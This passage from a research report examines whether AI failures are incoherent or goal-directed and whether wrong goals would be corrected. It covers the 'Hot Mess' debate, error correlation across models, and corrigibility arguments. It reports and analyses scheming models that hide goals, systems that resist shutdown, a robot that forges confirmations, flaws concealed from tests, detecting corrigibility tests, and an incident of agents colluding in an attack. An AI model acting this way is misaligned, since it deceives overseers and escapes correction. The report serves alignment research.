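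A synthetic experiment gave a clearer trend. Hägele and colleagues wrote an optimiser that takes fixed-length steps down a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped loss whose steepest direction curves 50 times as strongly as its flattest. They trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict each step from the current position. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, predicting each new step from the position it had reached.

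Larger transformers ended with less error, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose. It also rose during a run, although it levelled off sooner in the smaller models, which lost the right path and stalled. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Here, however, "variance" means variation between runs with different starting points. The transformers always chose the most likely digit, so a second run from the same starting point would be identical. Even the original optimiser would have some variance, because its fixed-length steps keep overshooting the minimum. A perfect imitator would probably end up scattered around the minimum with almost no bias, which would give it an error-incoherence close to 1.

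### Does variance build up along a run?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance usually accumulates over a run unless something actively corrects it, but they did not test this mechanism. In the recursion from the first section, their suggestion corresponds to a factor r of 1 or more, but the final answers don't show how a deviation changes from one step to the next.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that when an agent takes a step off the usual path to a solution, its next step is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. If each step depended only on the one before, this effect would fade quickly, to about 5 points after two steps and about 1 after three. The paper instead describes the result as a random walk with compounding divergence. For deviations to compound, recovery must become harder as the agent moves farther from the path, which the paper also claims.

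Other evidence suggests that agents often miss chances to correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Errors typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, a deviation was flagged but never removed. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct such errors and go on to succeed.

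### Objections, replies and revisions

Soon after its publication, *The Hot Mess of AI* drew criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The central objection in the most detailed post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, is that error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance and does not measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%, but it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of zero.

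The authors replied that they had separated the two on purpose. Developers already work hard to reduce total error, and the authors wanted to know what the remaining errors would look like. They also argued that a powerful model with little bias would be less dangerous, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next.

That reply depends on a second disputed point, the difference between consistency across attempts and consistency within one attempt. An agent might choose a different harmful plan on each run but follow every plan competently to the end. Its errors would look incoherent across runs, even though it steadily pursued a goal within each one. The authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They said they had measured only whether errors agree across samples, not how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one run fit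 together.

The post also criticizes the paper for excluding by assumption deceptive schemers, models that hide a harmful goal and behave well until they can act on it. The authors answered that such a model would consistently produce a wrong outcome, so its failures would count as bias. This is true if the measurements include situations in which the model acts on its goal, but measurements taken only while it behaves well would not show that bias.

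Another dispute is whether wrong answers to exam questions are evidence about goals. The critic argued that the small transformers in the synthetic experiment failed because they lacked ability, and that such failures reveal little about what a far more capable system would try to do. The authors replied that trends in small models have often predicted the behaviour of larger ones, and that they trust such measurements more than thought experiments. However, the trends that have held up best concern the size of the loss. The trend in the loss's composition on hard questions is much noisier and differs between model families.

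One commenter called the result on length trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes. But more mistakes do not have to mean more variance. The BERT models that nearly always misjudged the same passive sentences, whatever their random seed, made many mistakes with little variation. The effect of length also appears when answers to the same question are split at the median length.

The critic had a stronger case on model size. Error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the language-model experiments. With Gemma3, for instance, it fell on four of the five question groups. The authors responded that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, because both the survey and the synthetic task showed a rise. But neither measures how language models perform on ordinary tasks, and the survey measures only opinions.

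The critic also disputed a mathematical argument by Hägele and colleagues, that systems which optimise a fixed loss make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a rule). The critic objected that systems which write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training produces them. Hägele and colleagues agreed, and said they meant only that every such property takes effort to create. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect consistency to be harder to train than any other such property.

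Hägele and colleagues admitted that they had written their first blog post hastily and that parts of it overstated the results. In the revised post, they use the term "error incoherence" and explain that it describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. They now call its relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. In the abstract of the paper, published at ICLR 2026, they likewise say that the effect of model size depends on the task and the experiment. But they still predict more incoherent failures on harder tasks and suggest that AI systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

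Hägele and colleagues make an exception to that prediction for cases where the training objective differs from what its designers intended. They count this difference as one part of bias, along with the model's average departure from the objective. They believe the difference was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they expect it to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces only the other errors. They therefore recommend more work on badly chosen objectives.

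A separate post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding on length but argues that the measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025. Studies of later models mostly use other measures, but they also find large differences between attempts. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent worked on real problems in AI research and beat the strongest existing method in only 1 of 15 runs. The paper compares this result to the incoherence Hägele and colleagues found, but doesn't separate bias from variance.

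Newer models fail consistently on some tasks but not on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at least once on 47.9% of 48 tasks in a category called "go", but succeeded all three times on only 29.2%. It failed every attempt at 18 tasks in the "divert" category. Eleven of 13 agents did not succeed on all three attempts at any task in that category.

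A model's attempts at a task can vary even when they all fail. GLM-5.3-Flash, another model in the test, also failed every "divert" task on every attempt, but its best and worst scores on the same task differed by an average of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 5. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes a similar path and uses similar resources.

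Inconsistency can also become smaller without becoming rarer. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) used betting questions with several possible outcomes, exactly one of which can happen. It divided each question among different models and measured how far their combined probabilities were from a consistent set. The average departure fell by 39%, from 0.118 with mid-range models to 0.072 with a group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Some inconsistency still appeared in 97.8% of cases, up from 94%.

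A model's answers may also contradict each other in the same way every time. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability of rain tomorrow, and a probability that a match will go ahead of 20% if it rains and 80% if it doesn't. These answers imply a 50% probability that the match will go ahead. If the model always gives 70% instead, its answers have no variance, but they are inconsistent by 20 percentage points. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates such lasting contradictions from noise by eliciting the same probabilities with three different wordings. If the gap averages out across wordings, it is noise, but if it stays away from zero under every wording, the model's judgements are inconsistent.

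METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of shared aims. This incident counts against the view that AI failures will mostly resemble accidents. One incident can't show how common such failures are, but it shows that errors in separate runs can reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

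### Averaging and the errors that models share

Models may make the same mistakes even without communicating, which limits ensembling, a common remedy for inconsistency that combines several answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged.

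In the earlier example, with a squared bias of 0.32 and a variance of 0.48, averaging four answers would reduce the total error from 0.80 to 0.44. Averaging 32 would reduce it to 0.335, and no number of answers could bring it below 0.32.

A majority vote can make a bias worse. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to 25%. Averaging also does little for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't return to the same situation and try again.

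Combining different models would help more if their biases were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking 15 small models questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average. But the average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Other possible causes are features of the questions and similar training text.

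A short formula shows how much such a correlation matters. If M models have average errors with the same variance V and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their combined error is

V · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.65, combining 15 models leaves 67% of V, and combining infinitely many leaves 65%. If the errors were independent, 15 models would leave only 7%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor for groups of language models. It also states that adding another accurate model can make a group worse if the new model reinforces an existing mistake.

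Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when both were accurate, or when they had the same developer or underlying architecture. The study of small models found no clear effect of a shared model family, so the effect of a common origin may depend on the task or model size.

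Models can also differ consistently from each other. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses on the same data, and their results varied widely. For some hypotheses, a single choice of method explained most of the variation. On a question about market efficiency, all agents based on Anthropic's Opus model chose one type of measure, while 87% of those based on its Sonnet model chose another. Asking only Opus, even repeatedly, would have made it seem that there was only one way to do the analysis. A mixed group reveals the disagreement, but the average of its results depends on how many agents of each kind it contains.

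A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model when the models share a misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote reached an accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

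## Arguments about whether errors in a system's goals would be corrected

Asking a model the same question many times shows whether it repeats a mistake, but not whether anything would correct a wrong goal behind the mistake. In this section, a system's goal is the outcome its choices tend to bring about across many situations. The arguments below mostly concern systems more capable than any researchers have tested, so they rest on reasoning, though recent experiments provide evidence about some of their premises.

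### Systems that help to repair themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument that errors in a system's goals would be corrected in a 2017 essay. He calls a system corrigible if it keeps people informed, leaves them in control, and helps them find and fix its mistakes.

Suppose a system has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences and designs its own successor. Most systems would build a successor that shares their preferences, so the distortion would persist and each generation could add new errors, which is drift, with r equal to 1. A corrigible system would instead build a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Each generation would come closer to what the overseer wants, so r would be below 1. Christiano concludes that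 a broad basin of attraction surrounds acceptable behaviour, and that developers only have to get close enough to it.

The argument applies only to errors that leave the system still wanting to be corrected. Christiano excludes systems that accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term aims, since a slight difference in aims would give them a reason to resist. He also acknowledges that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations.

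Paul Christiano expects corrigibility to come from training a system to do what its overseer would approve of at each step. He argues that people want to stay in control, so a system that predicts their approval well would let them, and that more capable systems should predict it better.

A simpler argument for correction does not depend on the system's cooperation, because training penalises every deviation that lowers the score. Suppose a model has learned never to lie, but its trainers want it to mislead a murderer about where a victim is hiding. One training example of this case penalises the simple rule, and later examples can refine the rule further. On this view, r is below 1 for any deviation that changes a scored answer, whether the deviation concerns facts or goals.

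### False beliefs and wrong goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training corrects false beliefs but not necessarily wrong goals. A false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, and training fixes the cause. A faulty way of forming beliefs produces wrong predictions on many subjects, so many kinds of data help correct it. But a system with a wrong goal may still predict everything correctly.

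Two delivery robots could have different goals, one to get parcels to customers and the other to collect customers' confirmations. If customers in training confirm every parcel that arrives and no others, both robots score the same, so the difference between their goals is a flat direction. Once the robots can forge confirmations, they behave differently, because forging serves only the second robot's goal. Learning more about the confirmation system then makes the second robot more harmful, and nothing it observes counts as an error by its own standard.

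Yudkowsky gives human evolution as a real example. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people invented contraception once they became capable enough. He adds that human raters make systematic errors, so the training signal itself pushes the system towards the wrong goals. He also thinks that capability works against corrigibility, because being switched off would make a system less able to achieve almost any goal. In this report's terms, this pressure would amplify small departures from corrigibility.

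One reply is that the contrast depends on which examples the trainers include. Training penalises a wrong goal as soon as an example exposes it, and it doesn't penalise a false belief about something that never comes up. The remaining disagreement is about what happens outside the training examples, where false beliefs are more likely to be corrected than wrong goals. A system in use can still see whether its predictions come true, but it gets no such signal about its goal unless people keep checking and the system accepts their corrections. Christiano's proposal is meant to supply that signal.

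The evolutionary example is also disputed. In the comments on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, one reader objects that most people in rich countries still have children despite contraception. Another replies that family size falls with education and income, and that fertility below replacement leads towards having no descendants. If each generation is three quarters the size of the last, about 6% of the population remains after ten generations. The two readers disagree mainly about whether a partial match with the original objective counts as success.

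Fine-tuning a language model on only good examples can make its behaviour worse in situations those examples don't cover. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their own context, then tested them in contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% in tests on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% in tests on privacy.

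A restoring force can depend on what the training loss covered, as a much simpler system shows. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow one learned rule and together grow a picture. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) compared ten models trained only to grow a picture, ten also trained on finished pictures, and ten also trained to repair damage. All 30 passed the same quality test after 96 steps. After 4,096 steps, eight of the ten trained only to grow the picture had lost it, while the other 20 models had kept it. This is only an analogy for correcting errors in goals, because a picture is not a goal.

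### Tidying a tangled mind

In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making …*, Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clear goal. Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess conjecture also predicts incoherence, but Soares expects these minds to resolve their internal conflicts as they become more capable, until a superintelligent system acts as if it had a single goal.

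The discussion under the post gives the example of a system that wants to make water and discovers that water comes in a heavy and a light form. It might use its resources to turn each form into the other and back, decide that only heavy water counts, or settle on a 90:10 split. The first outcome is unstable, because each side of the conflict would gain by disabling the other or reaching a compromise. But resolving the conflict does not favour the kind of water the designers had in mind. The restoring force acts on the inconsistency, and small differences in how the system reflects can decide which goal it ends up with. Soares argues that by then the system will no longer let anyone change its goal.

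One commenter doubts the premise, since humans are the only general intelligence we know and they remain uncertain about their goals.

Alex Turner gives a different reply. He described how developers might train a system to value diamonds by rewarding it near a diamond after each task. Soares objects that this would also produce related desires, such as one for glittering things, and that reflection might favour any of them. Turner answers that a system whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any change to its values that led to fewer diamonds, so the system itself would supply a restoring force.

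That force pulls towards whatever goal the system has at the time, though. A system that had come to value shiny things would protect that goal for the same reason. Turner's argument therefore works only if the system already has the right goal, and he names a failure at that stage as one of the main ways his plan could go wrong.

Another commenter suggests training the system on reflection as well, by rewarding it when it reflects and concludes that it wants more diamonds. But this would also reward a system that merely claimed to have reached that conclusion.

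### When testing runs out of visible errors

Jeremy Gillen criticizes the basin picture itself in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He agrees that developers can improve a system by testing it and fixing what fails, but thinks they will run out of visible errors before they reach the important ones. He compares them to someone who builds a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks and drag, but not what a storm will do to the hull after ten years at sea. The builder needs a theory of how the sea differs from the lake to predict that.

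In Gillen's comparison, the storm comes after an AI system has helped run ten large research projects, improved itself, and thought at length about its own aims. Several kinds of flaw could go undetected in every earlier test. The system might have a desire that it can't yet act on, or a habit of deference that it would drop after examining it. A corrigible system would want to report such flaws, but it would mostly have to guess how it would behave in future, as its developers do.

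Suppose tests can reveal 80 of a system's 100 flaws, and each round of repairs removes half of the visible flaws that remain. After seven rounds, fewer than one visible flaw is left, but the 20 hidden ones are still there. If one repair in ten only hides a flaw from the tests, the hidden total rises to 28. The test results look like convergence, with r at 0.5, but r is 1 for the flaws they miss. Gillen considers hidden flaws especially likely in machine learning, where the easiest repair is to train against examples of the bad behaviour, which removes the behaviour from the tests whether or not it removes the cause.

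He answers several objections. He agrees that better tools for inspecting a model's internals would improve the odds, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly. Developers could also introduce each change slowly and keep testing throughout, but a capable system might recognise the tests. Reading the system's written reasoning may not help either, because a flaw might not appear there until circumstances change.

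A commenter pressed Gillen on an intermediate case, in which a system notices a problem while it would still report it. Gillen conceded that this could happen when a change is gradual, but he expects most changes to be fast. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, which gives a pastor time to intervene, and Gillen agreed that the analogy was decent. How much the basin helps therefore depends partly on how quickly a system's view of its own goals changes, which nobody has measured in the systems Gillen has in mind.

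Gillen concludes that the approach will almost certainly fail. He reached this estimate by listing possible flaws and judging how plausible each was, and he admits that this method can err in either direction.

### Whether early chance can choose a goal

If training can reach several goals that score similarly, a chance event early in training may push a system towards one of them, and more of the same data will then keep it there, an effect called path dependence. The random seed can determine which of two grammar rules a model learns in this way, but the evidence that the same happens with goals is less direct.

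Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. They varied the learning schedule to steer runs towards different solutions, but found no convincing case of better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This counts against path dependence during fine-tuning, although other schedules might have succeeded. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted how aligned their answers would be afterwards, so earlier training had partly determined the outcome.

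Differences from pre-training can outlast later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI to one model's pre-training data. After identical further training, that model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text. But a model pre-trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the baselines, so models don't simply keep the tendencies they start with. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the mix of responses in pre-training affected how far later misalignment spread. On the hardest task, the misalignment rate outside the fine-tuned area ranged from about 7% to 15% depending on the mix. On the easiest, it ranged from 15% to 18%.

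The researchers chose these differences in data, so the results show that a model's history matters, but not that chance decides its goals. To show that it does, researchers would need to do many training runs that differ only in their random seed, then test the models in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

### Disturbing a disposition and continuing to train

The views make different predictions about a goal that someone deliberately disturbs before training continues.

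| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Training corrects visible deviations | The goal returns if the disturbance changes scored behaviour |
| Christiano | A corrigible system also helps to correct errors that the scoring misses |
| Yudkowsky | The disturbance persists if it shows only outside the training situations |
| Soares | Conflicts disappear as the system becomes more capable, but similar systems may settle on different goals |
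| Gillen | The disturbance disappears from the tests and may reappear when conditions change |

Some experiments find that models return to earlier trained dispositions, though not necessarily the ones developers want. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that they tend to revert towards their pre-trained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that pre-training has the stronger influence because it uses far more data. In tests with three Llama models, Ji and colleagues found a lower training loss when they moved a model back towards an earlier stage of alignment training than when they moved it forward. The two directions used different data, so part of the gap could be due to one data set being easier to predict.

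Even when a model's behaviour returns to its original state, traces of the disturbance can remain. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, then reversed the training until their scores matched the original ones. The models still gave the data from the initial training a higher probability than the original model did. Longer initial training made the behaviour faster to restore and generally left a larger trace.

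Such traces can affect a model's later behaviour. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites work in which content a model had apparently unlearned came back after harmless further training. In its own experiments, a trait left in the optimiser's running average of gradients had no visible effect at first, but later updates made it appear without any more of the original data. This fits Gillen's worry that a flaw can remain after tests stop detecting it.

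Apparent correction can also be an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. When the responses were similar in length, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, which suggests that their behaviour followed the latest data and had little tendency to favour either state.

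Developers can add a pull deliberately. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty raises the loss as a model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Let x be 0 at the reference behaviour and 1 at the behaviour that new data favour. If the data pull with strength h and the penalty with strength β, the model settles where

h · (1 − x) = β · x

which gives x = h/(h + β). With equal strengths, the model moves halfway, and with a penalty three times as strong, it moves a quarter of the way. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that stronger penalties generally moved models back towards the reference, whether the original shift had been harmful or beneficial. The penalty therefore also preserves any error in the reference model's goals.

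These experiments test claims about training, but not Christiano's basin claim, because they did not ask a model to help redesign itself. A direct test would give systems known flaws, let them work on their own successors, and count how often they reported flaws that their overseers' tests had missed. Good results would be hard to interpret for a very capable system because, as Gillen points out, a system can easily pass a corrigibility test if it can detect that it is being tested.
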